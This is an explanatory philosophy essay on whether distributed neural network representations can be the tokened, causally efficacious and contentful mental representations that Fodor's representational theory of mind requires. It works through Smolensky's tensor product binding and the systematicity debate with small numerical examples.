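# Whether distributed neural representations can be tokened mental representations with semantic content

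## What do "tokened", "distributed" and "representation" mean here?

The representational theory of mind holds that to have a thought is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation, and that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. Its best-known defender, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, took as his model the digital computer, which stores each symbol at its own address. But in artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, an item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many simple units, and the same units carry many other items too. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether such patterns can serve as the inner representations the theory requires.

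The answer is trivially yes if "representation" means what machine-learning researchers mean by it, which is more or less any internal encoding that a model can use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that the word used this way no longer picks out a useful kind of thing, and cites the philosopher William Ramsey's jibe that the representational theory is turning into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, by contrast find the engineering usage productive and think it still has some connection to the philosophical one, since in both cases one thing stands for another. But a philosopher who wants to draw conclusions about minds has to explain what makes one thing stand for another, which an engineer can leave open.

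### Fodor's two theses

Fodor (1987), in *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, began with how people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour, which is by citing beliefs, desires, hopes and fears. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude (believing, hoping) toward a proposition (that it will rain). They have two features that seldom go together. Beliefs can be true or false, and desires fulfilled or frustrated, depending on how the world is, and these states also cause things. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father is true because of what Claudius did, and the same belief makes Hamlet behave badly to Gertrude. Fodor wanted a scientific psychology that gives meaning and causal power to the same state.

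Fodor's theory has two parts. The first is that an organism has an attitude toward the proposition P if and only if it bears the right relation to a mental representation that means P. Believing and hoping differ in the relation, but the representation may be the same. In Fodor's shorthand, a believer has the symbol "in the belief box" and a hoper has it "in the hope box", where the boxes are causal roles, not places in the head. The second part is about thinking: "Mental processes are causal sequences of tokenings of mental representations." When someone thinks that it is going to rain and so decides to go indoors, a tokening, or occurrence, of a representation that means "it is going to rain" causes a tokening of one that means "I will go indoors".

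"Tokening" comes from the distinction between types and tokens. A page on which the word "cat" appears three times contains one word type and three tokens of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a mental representation is a repeatable type, and a tokening is a mental event that instantiates it. Monday's thought that it will rain and Tuesday's thought that it will rain are two tokenings of one type. A system therefore tokens a representation only if such an event actually occurs in it. It is not enough that the system could produce the representation, or that an observer finds it useful to describe the system as if it had.

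A representation's vehicle is also distinct from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state, such as ink on paper, a voltage or a pattern of neural firing. The content is what the vehicle is about or means. An English sentence and its French translation are different vehicles with the same content. A vehicle also need not have the properties it represents, so the words "red barn" can be printed in black ink. Vehicle and content are easy to confuse in this field. Yetman notes that machine-learning writers sometimes use "feature" for the internal state and sometimes for the property, in the world or in the input, that the state represents.

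People have many beliefs that they are not currently thinking about. A person asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter without ever having considered it. The first thesis would be false if it required a token for every such belief, so Fodor amended it. In his amended version, an occurrent belief, one that is active now, requires an occurrent token, while a dispositional belief requires only a disposition to produce one. He thought this weaker requirement was enough for dispositional beliefs because a belief that stays dormant causes nothing.

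### What has to be explicit

Fodor summed this up in the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". If a thought is an event with effects in a mental process, the system must contain an explicit token with that thought's content. He said outright that the theory is false if such a thought can occur without such a token.

Daniel Dennett had already described a case where it seems to fail. In his 1977 review of Fodor's earlier book *The Language of Thought*, Dennett reported a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for prediction, since the program did bring its queen out early and an opponent could count on chasing it around the board. But the program contained no symbol that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from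 other computations. Dennett saw no reason to expect talk of human beliefs to correspond any more directly to what goes on inside the head.

Fodor replied by distinguishing rules from the things they operate on. A system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it, because the rule may lie in how the hardware works. Some rules have to be built in this way, since a computer whose principles of operation were all merely written down would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with the principles chalked on it. In the chess program, early queen development is a built-in rule that the program never consults. The program does operate on actual and possible positions, which it represents with explicit symbols. Fodor concluded that a system must represent its "data structures" explicitly but may or may not represent its program that way.

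The reply is a good one, but it depends on being able to tell whether consulting a rule is a step in the system's operation or only a description of its overall behavior. For a conventional program, someone can find out by reading the code. A trained network's code specifies only how units combine numbers, so the question has to be answered by experiment. The network's connections determine how one state leads to the next, which makes them the natural counterpart of built-in rules, and on Fodor's account they need not represent anything explicitly. His account instead requires explicit representation in the network's passing states of activity.

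Fodor also considered the opposite mismatch, representations without attitudes. Tying a shoe may involve many small symbol-handling operations (find the left lace, flex this finger) that correspond to nothing the person believes or wants. This didn't trouble him, because the theory was never meant to match common sense in every case, just as chemistry doesn't have to count the contents of the Charles River as pure H₂O. So a system might token representations even if we haven't settled whether it believes anything.

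### With or without a language of thought

Neither thesis refers to words, grammar or parts. Fodor himself believed something stronger, the language of thought hypothesis, which adds that mental representations resemble sentences in having compositional structure. Complex representations have simpler ones as constituents, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the constituents and how they fit together. For Fodor a constituent is literally a part, so anyone who tokens a representation that means *P and Q* thereby tokens one that means *P* and one that means *Q*.

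In 1987 Fodor combined the two, placing the language of thought "at the heart" of the representational theory. Others have kept them separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry groups the two theses together and treats compositionality as a separate commitment. Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, does much the same, and adds to the stronger view the requirement that mental operations be causally sensitive to the structure of the representations. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, pointed out that Fodor's arguments for a language-like system are in an appendix and are independent of the book's main case. Even Fodor later described the representational theory as "a loose confederation of theses" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*).

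A system could satisfy the weaker view without satisfying the stronger one. A creature might have a few hundred inner states, each as unstructured as the colour of a traffic light. State 17 means that it is going to rain, state 42 means that the creature will go indoors, and state 17 causes state 42. Both theses are true of this creature, though none of its states has constituents. The creature would be limited, because it would need a new state for every new thought. That limit is a reason to doubt that human minds work this way, but not to deny that the creature tokens representations.

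Fodor would not have been quite satisfied. He was most impressed by the theory's explanation of why thoughts tend to cause other thoughts that make sense in light of them. Someone who believes that Claudius killed Hamlet's father will tend to believe that somebody did, and the second belief follows logically from the first. Computers show how a mechanism can do this. A computer responds only to a symbol's form, or syntax, much as a lock responds only to the shape of a key, but it can be designed so that its transitions between symbols preserve truth. Nothing comparable explains why 17 leads to 42 in the traffic-light creature, where each link is a separate brute fact.

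That loss of explanatory power is why the debate over networks started with structure. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks either lack constituents or merely implement a classical symbol system. But the lock-and-key story does not require symbols to have literal shapes. In a note, Fodor allows that any property that brings symbol tokens under causal laws would do in principle, and he observes that real computers use electromagnetic states. A pattern of activity could therefore qualify as a symbol token.

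### Patterns over units

A neural network consists of units, each with an activity level, which is a number. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. A unit's input is the sum of the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, describe information processing as the formation of patterns of activation through these excitatory and inhibitory influences. An activation vector is the list of activity levels of a group of units at one moment.

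The most straightforward way to represent things in a network is to give each thing a unit of its own. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, by their definition, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Four units that are either on (1) or off (0) are enough to show the difference. A local code would use them for four items. Here is a distributed code that gets six items out of them by switching on two units at a time:

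| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gorilla | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| kettle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lemon | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ladder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| violin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit is on in three of the six patterns. Unit 1 is on for chimpanzees, gorillas and kettles, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. But each whole pattern is specific to one item, and the rest of a network can use that. For example, a fifth unit could receive input from these four with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The chimpanzee pattern would give it an input of 2, the violin pattern −2, and each of the others 0. If the fifth unit switches on only when its input exceeds 1, it responds to chimpanzees and nothing else in the table.

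Learning changes the weights, so items that share units also share its effects. Hinton and colleagues use the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose the four units also feed an output for "likes onions", and the network learns the new fact by raising the weights from units 1 and 2, which are active for chimpanzee, by 0.5 each. The output for chimpanzee rises by 1. The output for gorilla rises by 0.5, since the gorilla pattern includes unit 1, and this looks like a sensible generalization from one ape to another. But the output for kettle also rises by 0.5, which is wrong. Hinton and colleagues call the effect generalization when it helps and interference when it does harm. A network with more units can give the two apes heavily overlapping patterns and give kettle a pattern that overlaps little with either.

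One reason to accept this is efficiency, and Hinton and colleagues show that the gains can be large. Suppose a network has to encode the position of a point in a space of *k* dimensions, and each of its *n* units is on whenever the point lies in that unit's zone, of radius *r*. As the point moves along a line, the pattern changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone. The number of crossings, and therefore the accuracy of the code, is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). So the code becomes more accurate as the zones get larger, even though each unit becomes less specific. In six dimensions, doubling the radius improves accuracy by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. This advantage holds only when there are few points to encode at once.

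That condition matters in the small example too. Suppose the network has to carry two items together by adding their vectors, which researchers now call superposition. Chimpanzee plus violin, gorilla plus ladder, and kettle plus lemon all give (1, 1, 1, 1). The chimpanzee detector receives an input of 0 from this vector and stays off, even when one of the items added was a chimpanzee. Four units are too few, and larger networks can do much better if only a few items are present at a time. Still, the example shows that a network can't always recover an item that contributed to a vector.

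In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, the interpretability researcher Olah (2023) argues that the word "distributed" covers two strategies. Olah illustrates them with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. In the first strategy, which Olah calls composition, a network might have one unit each for red, green, circle and square, and represent a red circle by switching on two of them. In the second, superposition, the most extreme version assigns an arbitrary on-off pattern to each combination, so that four units cover up to sixteen coloured shapes and no single unit has much meaning on its own. Both codes fit the 1986 definition, but only the compositional code has parts that stand for parts of the content, a difference that matters for a language of thought. Olah adds that the strategies compete for the same capacity, though a network can mix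 them when combinations of many features are rare.

Hinton and colleagues say that inactive patterns "do not exist anywhere". The network can re-create them because its weights have changed, and each weight helps to store many patterns. This is compatible with Fodor's treatment of standing beliefs, which requires only a disposition to produce a token. Chalmers (2025) makes the same distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where a network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Hinton and colleagues saw distributed representations as a way of implementing symbolic schemes such as semantic networks, with some unexpected properties, rather than as an alternative to them.

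### Three requirements

With this vocabulary the demands of the representational theory come down to three questions about any candidate state in a network.

1. *Tokening.* Is there a determinate state that occurs when the system entertains the content?
2. *Causal efficacy.* Does that state cause what follows in virtue of what makes it that representation?
3. *Content.* Does the state have a content that can be wrong?

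Tokening is less simple than the table suggests, because real activity levels come in degrees. The vector (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) isn't in the table, but it gives the chimpanzee detector an input of 1.4, which is enough to switch it on, so it arguably counts as another token of the same type. A type of representation in a network will usually be a region or a direction in the space of possible vectors, and we need a criterion for its boundaries. The vectors' effects on the rest of the network are a plausible criterion, and a much better one than the researcher's convenience.

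To meet the causal requirement, a state must have its downstream effects because of the property that makes it a token of its type (shape for a written symbol, pattern for a network). Causing something is not enough, since almost any internal state of a network does that. Suppose the four units fed a further unit with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1. Every item in the table would then give it an input of exactly 2. The chimpanzee pattern would be a cause of what happened next, but its being the chimpanzee pattern would make no difference, because the kettle pattern would have had the same effect. Yetman makes the point with a paper map of Toronto, which can guide a walk through the city and can also soak up spilled milk. Only in the first use does the map's effect depend on the information it carries about the streets. The requirement can be met without meaning itself causing anything, and Fodor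 never claimed that meaning does.

Information is easier to come by than either of these. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy, or average uncertainty. If the six items in the table are equally likely, uncertainty about which one is present is log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. Learning whether unit 1 is on leaves three possibilities, or about 1.58 bits. Unit 1 alone therefore carries exactly one bit about which item is present, but it represents none of them. Yetman treats carrying information as only one of four conditions that together suffice for representation. The system must also be able to exploit the information, this use must enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and the state must play a causal part in the mechanism behind that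 behaviour. Finding the information with a probe, a simple model trained to read a property off the activation vectors, bears most directly on the first condition.

A state with semantic content can be wrong about what it represents, whereas a state that merely responds to something cannot. On the representational theory, a belief is false because the representation involved is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of Angie, who believes that David stole a candy bar. If he did not, her belief is false because the representation she is related to is false. Correlation alone does not allow for this kind of error. Landau and Keren give the usual illustration, which goes back to Fodor. A state that normally occurs when a dog is in view also occurs one dark evening when a horse is in view. If the state means whatever causes it,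 then it means *dog or horse* and is correct both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and rival theories of content are in large part attempts to solve it.

The small network's chimpanzee pattern is a determinate state, and with the right weights its effects depend on its being that pattern. But nothing in the network makes the pattern represent chimpanzees. Whoever drew up the table chose the labels in its first column, and swapping "chimpanzee" and "kettle" would leave every activation and weight unchanged.

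## Are the parts of a thought tokened when only one whole pattern is active?

A list of patterns may be enough for chimpanzees and kettles. Thoughts are harder because different thoughts can involve the same things. The thought that Jack loves Jill involves the same two people and the same relation as the thought that Jill loves Jack, and Fodor explained this by supposing that the two thoughts literally have the same parts. A network that carries a whole thought as one pattern of activity may contain no such parts. Fodor and his colleagues considered this a fatal weakness in connectionism, the program of modelling the mind with neural networks.

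### The dilemma

Nobody seems able to think that Jack loves Jill without also being able to think that Jill loves Jack. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and argued that it is too pervasive to be an accident, and that a theory of the mind should guarantee it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's own explanation, which they called Classical, is that mental representations have the compositional structure of a language of thought and that mental processes respond to that structure. One rule can therefore take any representation of the form P&Q and produce P, however complicated P is. They meant both claims literally. The parts must correspond to physical structures in the brain, and those structures must cause the behavior.

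Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compared two simple machines. One has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Both machines get from A&B to A, but every "A&B" on the tape contains an "A", while the node labelled "A&B" does not. Only the node's label has parts, and the network would run the same way without its labels. It would also run without a node for B.

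A connectionist then has two options. If the network's representations have no constituents, it is an accident of the wiring that a network able to think one thought can also think related ones. If they do have constituents, and the network's processes respond to them, then the network merely implements a Classical system, much as machine language implements Fortran, and connectionism is a theory of the mind's hardware. Two decades later, McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, defended this challenge against critics who denied that thought is systematic and others who claimed not to understand the idea.

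Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think that spreading a representation over many units gives it constituents. A constituent is a representation inside another representation, but the units of a distributed pattern need not represent anything by themselves. Similarly, the printed word "cat" consists of many specks of ink, none of which means anything.

That is correct, but it doesn't show that distributed patterns are no better off than single nodes. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn extended their argument to distributed patterns in one sentence of a footnote, and that the extension assumes a separate group of nodes for each representation. If two thoughts are different patterns over the same nodes, any network with the hardware for one has the hardware for the other. Lormand describes the remaining problem as one of programming the network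 so that if it can produce one pattern, it can also produce the other.

### Binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky, then a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, gave a general solution, briefly in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* and at length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). The 1990 paper says the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

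Smolensky treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Jack loves Jill", Jack fills the role of lover and Jill the role of beloved. Every filler has an activation vector and so does every role. To bind a filler to a role, one takes their tensor product, which is the list of all the products of an element of one vector with an element of the other. To represent the whole structure, one adds the bindings:

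s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

A small case shows what this does. Let Jack's vector be a = (1, 2) and Jill's be b = (3, 1), and leave out the verb. Each filler and each role has two elements, so a binding takes four units. It helps to picture them as two columns, with units 1 and 2 in the first column and units 3 and 4 in the second. The first column holds the filler multiplied by the first element of the role vector, and the second column holds the filler multiplied by the second element. Here are the results for two different choices of role vectors:

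| | Lover (1, 0), beloved (0, 1) | Lover (1, 1), beloved (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Jack as lover | (1, 2) and (0, 0) | (1, 2) and (1, 2) |
| Jill as beloved | (0, 0) and (3, 1) | (3, 1) and (−3, −1) |
| Sum: Jack loves Jill | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | (4, 3) and (−2, 1) |

With the first choice, Jack's vector occupies units 1 and 2, and Jill's occupies units 3 and 4. Smolensky calls such a scheme semi-local because it spreads each filler over several units but gives each role its own pool of units. He compares the pools to the registers of an ordinary computer. With the second choice, the first column is a + b and the second is a − b, so neither column holds (1, 2) or (3, 1). Half the sum of the columns is (1, 2) and half their difference is (3, 1), so both fillers can still be recovered exactly.

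The second scheme encodes the reversed sentence, "Jill loves Jack", as (4, 3) and (2, −1). The first column is unchanged because a + b equals b + a. Who loves whom depends only on the signs in the second column.

Smolensky shows that exact recovery is always possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. As more roles are added beyond that point, recovery gradually becomes less accurate. For example, if the thought gains a third role, the place, with the vector (1, 0), that vector is half the sum of the lover and beloved vectors. The procedure for recovering the lover then gives Jack's vector plus half the vector that fills the place role. Smolensky considered this gradual decline an advantage over registers, which work perfectly until they are full and then can store nothing more.

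The scheme also seems to provide systematicity. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, observes that a network that has vectors for Jack, Jill, loving and the roles, and can multiply and add them, can construct "Jack loves Jill", "Jill loves Jack", "Jack loves Jack" and "Jill loves Jill". A vector built this way can itself fill a role, so one thought can go inside another.

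### What a change of basis can decide

In the first scheme, Jack's vector seems to be tokened, because units 1 and 2 have activity levels 1 and 2. Is it also tokened in the second scheme, when the network is in the state (4, 3, −2, 1)? The second scheme differs from the first only by a change of basis, meaning a change in the axes used to describe the same point. A later unit that sums weighted inputs can compensate by using different weights, so every weighted sum available in one network is available in the other. For example, to get the first element of the lover's vector in the first scheme, a later unit takes unit 1 with a weight of 1. In the second, it takes units 1 and 3 with a weight of ½ each and receives ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1, as before.

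This is awkward for anyone who says that the first network tokens Jack's vector and the second doesn't. Fodor introduced tokens to explain what causes what, but here whether a network had the token would not affect anything downstream.

A vector is not necessarily tokened just because some choice of axes reveals it. If (4, 3) is the vector for Fred and (−2, 1) the vector for Wilma, the state (4, 3, −2, 1) means that Fred loves Wilma, but under another scheme the same state means that Jack loves Jill. Guarini reports that Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised this objection to Smolensky, since a vector is the sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways and nothing in the vector determines which is the right one. Guarini replies that the wiring determines it, and that a Classical system is in the same position. A machine could divide the string "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill",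 but it finds the words because its mechanism treats spaces as boundaries.

The reply seems right, but it makes a state's constituents depend partly on how the rest of the network uses the state. The units also have a physical significance that other sets of axes lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally take the tokens of mental representations to be neurological, so a token occurs in particular places. If unit 1 fails and drops to zero, the first network loses part of Jack and none of Jill, so the lover becomes (0, 2) and the beloved stays (3, 1). The same failure in the second network damages both, giving (−1, 2) and (1, 1). Most networks also apply a threshold or some other nonlinear function to each unit separately, and a change of basis alters that function.

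So redescribing a state along new axes neither creates tokens nor destroys them. The axes that matter are the ones along which the network's later steps respond, and someone has to find out which those are. (The same choice of axes returns when researchers use sparse decomposition on language models.)

### Fodor and McLaughlin's argument

Fodor and McLaughlin's 1990 answer to Smolensky starts from a definition, which Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought*: one expression is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened".

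1. To explain systematicity, a theory needs mental processes that respond causally to the constituents of representations.
2. Classical constituents are available to cause things, because a system can't token the whole without tokening them.
3. Vector constituents come with no such guarantee. The state (4, 3, −2, 1) can occur when no group of units is in the state (1, 2).
4. What is not tokened doesn't cause anything.
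5. So the constituents of Smolensky's vectors do not explain systematicity.

They add that Smolensky confuses having a structure with representing one. The phrase "a ladder with nine rungs" represents a structure with nine similar parts but doesn't itself have nine similar parts. Likewise, they say, a tensor product may represent a sentence's structure without having it. Aydede finds them not fully consistent here, since elsewhere they grant that tensor products have constituents "in an extended sense".

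The fourth step is hard to deny. Most critics of the argument dispute the third step. They try to show that vector constituents are present, or that they have causal effects without being present in the way a word is present in a sentence.

Even if every step of the argument is sound, the whole vector (4, 3, −2, 1) still occurs and has effects, and Fodor never disputed either point. If the representational theory needs only a token for each thought, a network of Smolensky's kind meets that requirement. Like the traffic-light creature, it would have a state for each thought, but this would not explain why its thoughts come in related groups or why one tends to follow logically from another.

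Fodor and McLaughlin also object that connectionism allows minds to be systematic but doesn't guarantee that they are. One can wire a network so that it can represent *aRb* if and only if it can represent *bRa*, but one can just as well wire it so that it can represent *aRb* if and only if it can represent the unrelated *zSq*. Guarini answers that this is true of connectionism in general but not of Smolensky's version, where the operations that produce one thought also produce related thoughts. This answer is fair, since Classicism also has to specify a particular kind of computer; many programs have no systematic abilities. But a defender of Smolensky then needs to give some reason to think that brains have this special architecture.

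### The coffee example

In another of Smolensky's examples, which Lormand describes in detail, the part that represents coffee is easy to find, but the trouble is that it depends on context. Each unit stands for a small feature, such as *upright container*, *hot liquid*, *burnt odor* or *brown liquid contacting porcelain*. Smolensky takes the pattern for a cup with coffee and switches off the units that belong to the pattern for an empty cup. In a Classical system, the remainder would be a symbol for coffee, the same symbol that appears in representations of a can with coffee or a tree with coffee. In Smolensky's network, the remainder is a pattern for hot brown liquid with a burnt smell and curved sides, touching porcelain. Smolensky calls it a representation of coffee in the context of a cup.

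The result differs in other contexts. Subtracting the can from the pattern for a can with coffee gives burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder. Subtracting the tree from a tree with coffee gives brown beans hanging in mid-air, and subtracting the man from a man with coffee gives a cup with coffee in it. Smolensky held that these patterns share only a family resemblance, and concluded that such a network has compositional structure in an approximate sense, which is not enough for a language of thought.

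The coffee units are active whenever the network represents a cup with coffee, so the network meets Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that the part occur with the whole. But only a repeatable type can be tokened, and "coffee" doesn't name a type of pattern in this network. The tensor product example has the reverse problem. Jack's vector is the same in every thought about Jack, but it may not appear anywhere in the units.

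Lormand thinks the patterns in Smolensky's coffee example only seem context-dependent because they have been assigned the wrong contents. If one unit means *hot liquid* and another means *burnt odor*, then the two together mean *hot liquid with a burnt odor* in every context, and never *coffee*. A creature that thinks of the liquid and the beans as coffee has to represent them as the same kind of stuff, and nothing in the example represents them that way. Lormand suspects that anything that did would be a context-independent symbol for coffee.

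This is a strong objection to the example as Smolensky gave it. He labelled the units with features that already have fixed meanings, so any pattern of active units will look like a list of features. Lormand concedes that the objection wouldn't apply to a network in which single units have no clear meaning, but argues that Smolensky would then have no ground for saying that the different coffee patterns differ in content.

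### Chords and tape recordings

Smolensky suggested that the constituents of a tensor product might be like the notes in a chord. The sound waves of the notes add up to one complicated wave. The notes do not lie side by side in that wave, but each seems to have effects of its own, since a listener can pick it out.

Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation that defends a Classical theory of honeybee cognition, considers this reply and several others on Fodor's behalf. Tetzlaff says that physics treats the waves in a chord as real. One wave passes through another without affecting its existence or properties, so the component waves are tokened even if nobody could identify them from the shape of the combined wave, and it is unsurprising that they have effects. A tensor product doesn't depend on its constituents in this way, because the vector can occur even if they never do.

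The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. A loudspeaker can play a chord containing an E with a single cone, which has only one position and one velocity at any moment. No separate source produces the E, but a tuning fork pitched at E will still hum. If the E is tokened in that sound, this seems to be because the sound is a sum that includes the E, and because some things respond to that component and not to the others. The same is true of Jack's vector. A later unit that takes the outputs of units 1 and 3, each with a weight of ½, receives the first element of the lover's vector, whoever the beloved is.

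Terence Horgan and John Tienson, two philosophers sympathetic to connectionism, offer a second analogy, in which a chord is recorded on magnetic tape as a single trace. One might say that the trace combines the patterns that the separate notes would have left, and that each pattern has its own effect when the tape is played. Tetzlaff repeats Fodor and McLaughlin's answer that counterfactual causes can't have actual effects. The pattern that one note alone would have left isn't on the tape. The tape carries information about the chord, but an arbitrary number assigned to each chord could carry the same information.

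Comparing the tape to arbitrary numbers is misleading. To find out whether chord number 4,071 contains an E, one has to look it up, and each new chord needs a new entry. With the tape, one filter tuned to E can detect it in every chord that contains it, including chords that nobody has recorded before. This works because the tape encodes the notes in a uniform way. A theory of systematicity needs this kind of uniformity, which an arbitrary numbering lacks. The uniform encoding doesn't settle whether the separate notes are *tokened* on the tape, and Tetzlaff's answer to that question may still be right.

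### Fodor's own criteria

The philosopher Robert Matthews thought that Fodor's general views about science committed him to vector constituents. Fodor held that a science is committed to whatever is essential to its explanations. He also held that a theory treats a property as causally effective if the theory implies that having the property is enough, by law and in suitable conditions, to cause a certain kind of event. Smolensky's explanations refer to vector constituents throughout, so Matthews thought the constituents met both conditions.

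Tetzlaff replies with a network that turns the vector for any ordered pair into the vector for the same pair reversed. One weight matrix extracts the first member, another extracts the second, and others put a vector into first or second place. Together they combine into a single matrix that reverses the pair in one step. Explaining why this works requires mentioning the members of the pair, but the explanation is algebraic and doesn't require an event in which one of those members occurs and causes something.

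In the second scheme, the four-unit network can get from "Jack loves Jill" to "Jill loves Jack" by reversing the signs of units 3 and 4, which turns (4, 3, −2, 1) into (4, 3, 2, −1). Neither column holds (1, 2) or (3, 1) at any stage.

Smolensky accepted that such explanations are "acausal" and defended them with an imaginary device called the Visa Box, which works out the total on a restaurant bill. It takes the subtotal including tax, the tax rate and the tip rate, where the tip is a percentage of the price of the food before tax. Suppose the subtotal is $108, the tax 8% and the tip 15%. The obvious method is to work out the price of the food, $100, and add 15% of it to the subtotal. The box multiplies the subtotal by (100 + 8 + 15)/(100 + 8) and gets $123. It never computes the price of the food, though explaining why the answer is right requires mentioning that price. Tetzlaff agrees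 that this is a good explanation of the box but doesn't accept the same strategy for systematicity. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, more bluntly compared the idea that an encoded tree "acausally" explains anything to the offer of a free lunch.

Tetzlaff's reply works against Matthews's general claim that vector constituents never meet Fodor's second criterion. If we add a detector unit that fires only when the lover is Jack, then a law connects the four-unit state's property of having Jack as lover with the detector's firing. The activity of individual units brings this about, but that can't disqualify the property, since Fodor lets a sail's being an airfoil have effects even though every push on the sail comes from air molecules. In the network that only reverses signs, nothing responds to Jack as such. So whether a constituent plays a causal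 role depends on the particular network, and the definition of a tensor product doesn't settle it.

### Distance in vector space

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued from geometry that a network's operations must depend causally on the constituents of its vectors. A network's behavior depends on the exact activity levels of its units, which fix the location of its state in the space of possible vectors. That location depends on which constituents the vector has and how they are arranged. Van Gelder added that thoughts with the same constituents lie closer together than unrelated thoughts do, so the network can process them in similar ways.

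Tetzlaff objects that "depends" changes meaning between the steps of the argument. Behavior depends causally on location, but location depends on constituents only as a sum depends on its terms, and 12 isn't an effect of 5 and 7. Tetzlaff also doubts that expressions with similar structures reliably have similar locations, citing a study by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues of networks trained on simple grammars. The correspondence held in small networks but weakened as the number of units grew.

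The worked example gives a further reason for doubt. "Jack loves Jill" and "Jill loves Jack" have the same constituents, but in the second scheme their vectors are √20, or about 4.5, apart. If we replace Jill with someone whose vector is nearly the same, say (3, 2), the new thought is (4, 4, −2, 0), which is only √2, or about 1.4, from the original. In this case distance depends on how much the people resemble each other, and we can infer little from it about which thoughts share constituents.

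Van Gelder and others also proposed that a network always token the simple vectors before building a complex one from them. Those earlier tokens would then be among the causes of whatever the complex vector does. Tetzlaff points out that the complex vector's effects don't depend on this history. A random glitch could put the four units into the state (4, 3, −2, 1) without Jack's vector ever having occurred, and everything afterward would be the same.

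### If the constituents are there after all

Horgan and Tienson gave up the claim that untokened constituents cause anything. They held instead that the *fact* that a vector has a certain constituent can be a cause, provided the vector carries the information that it has that constituent.

Tetzlaff argues against this. By Smolensky's definition, a vector has a constituent for Jack because it is the translation of a tree that contains "Jack", and the tree exists only in the theorist's description. Two vectors that share the constituent need have no physical property in common. A mechanism can respond reliably to such an abstract feature only if something represents it, so some vector would have to represent the fact that this state has a constituent for Jack. The state itself doesn't represent that fact, since it means only that Jack loves Jill. An untokened component can't represent it either,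 since it isn't there. That leaves some literal part of the state, a few of its units. But then the state has a representation as a literal part, contrary to the nonclassical theory. That part would also need a smaller part to carry information about *its* constituents, and the state would soon run out of units.

The argument is wrong that vectors with a shared constituent need have nothing physical in common. In every state of the four-unit network in which Jack is the lover, the activities of units 1 and 3 add up to 2, and those of units 2 and 4 add up to 4. These totals are as physical as the combined weight of two parcels on a scale, and a later unit can respond to them without anyone translating a tree. Tetzlaff's claim is more plausible for the looser property of having Jack as a constituent in any role. When Jack is the beloved, the differences equal 2 and 4 instead of the sums, and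 the list of alternatives grows with the number of roles. But a process that is sensitive to structure has to distinguish Jack the lover from Jack the beloved anyway.

If the totals do count as a tokening of Jack's vector, Tetzlaff returns to the original dilemma. Constituents that occur whenever the whole does are Classical constituents by Fodor and McLaughlin's definition. Tetzlaff writes out the grammar, with role vectors and filler vectors as the vocabulary and multiplication and addition as the ways of combining them. The same argument applies to the weights. The matrix that reverses a pair is built from matrices for extracting and replacing its members, which correspond to the steps of a Classical program. If vectors that have been added together are all present, matrices that have been added together should be present too. The network would then be an unusual implementation of a Classical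 machine.

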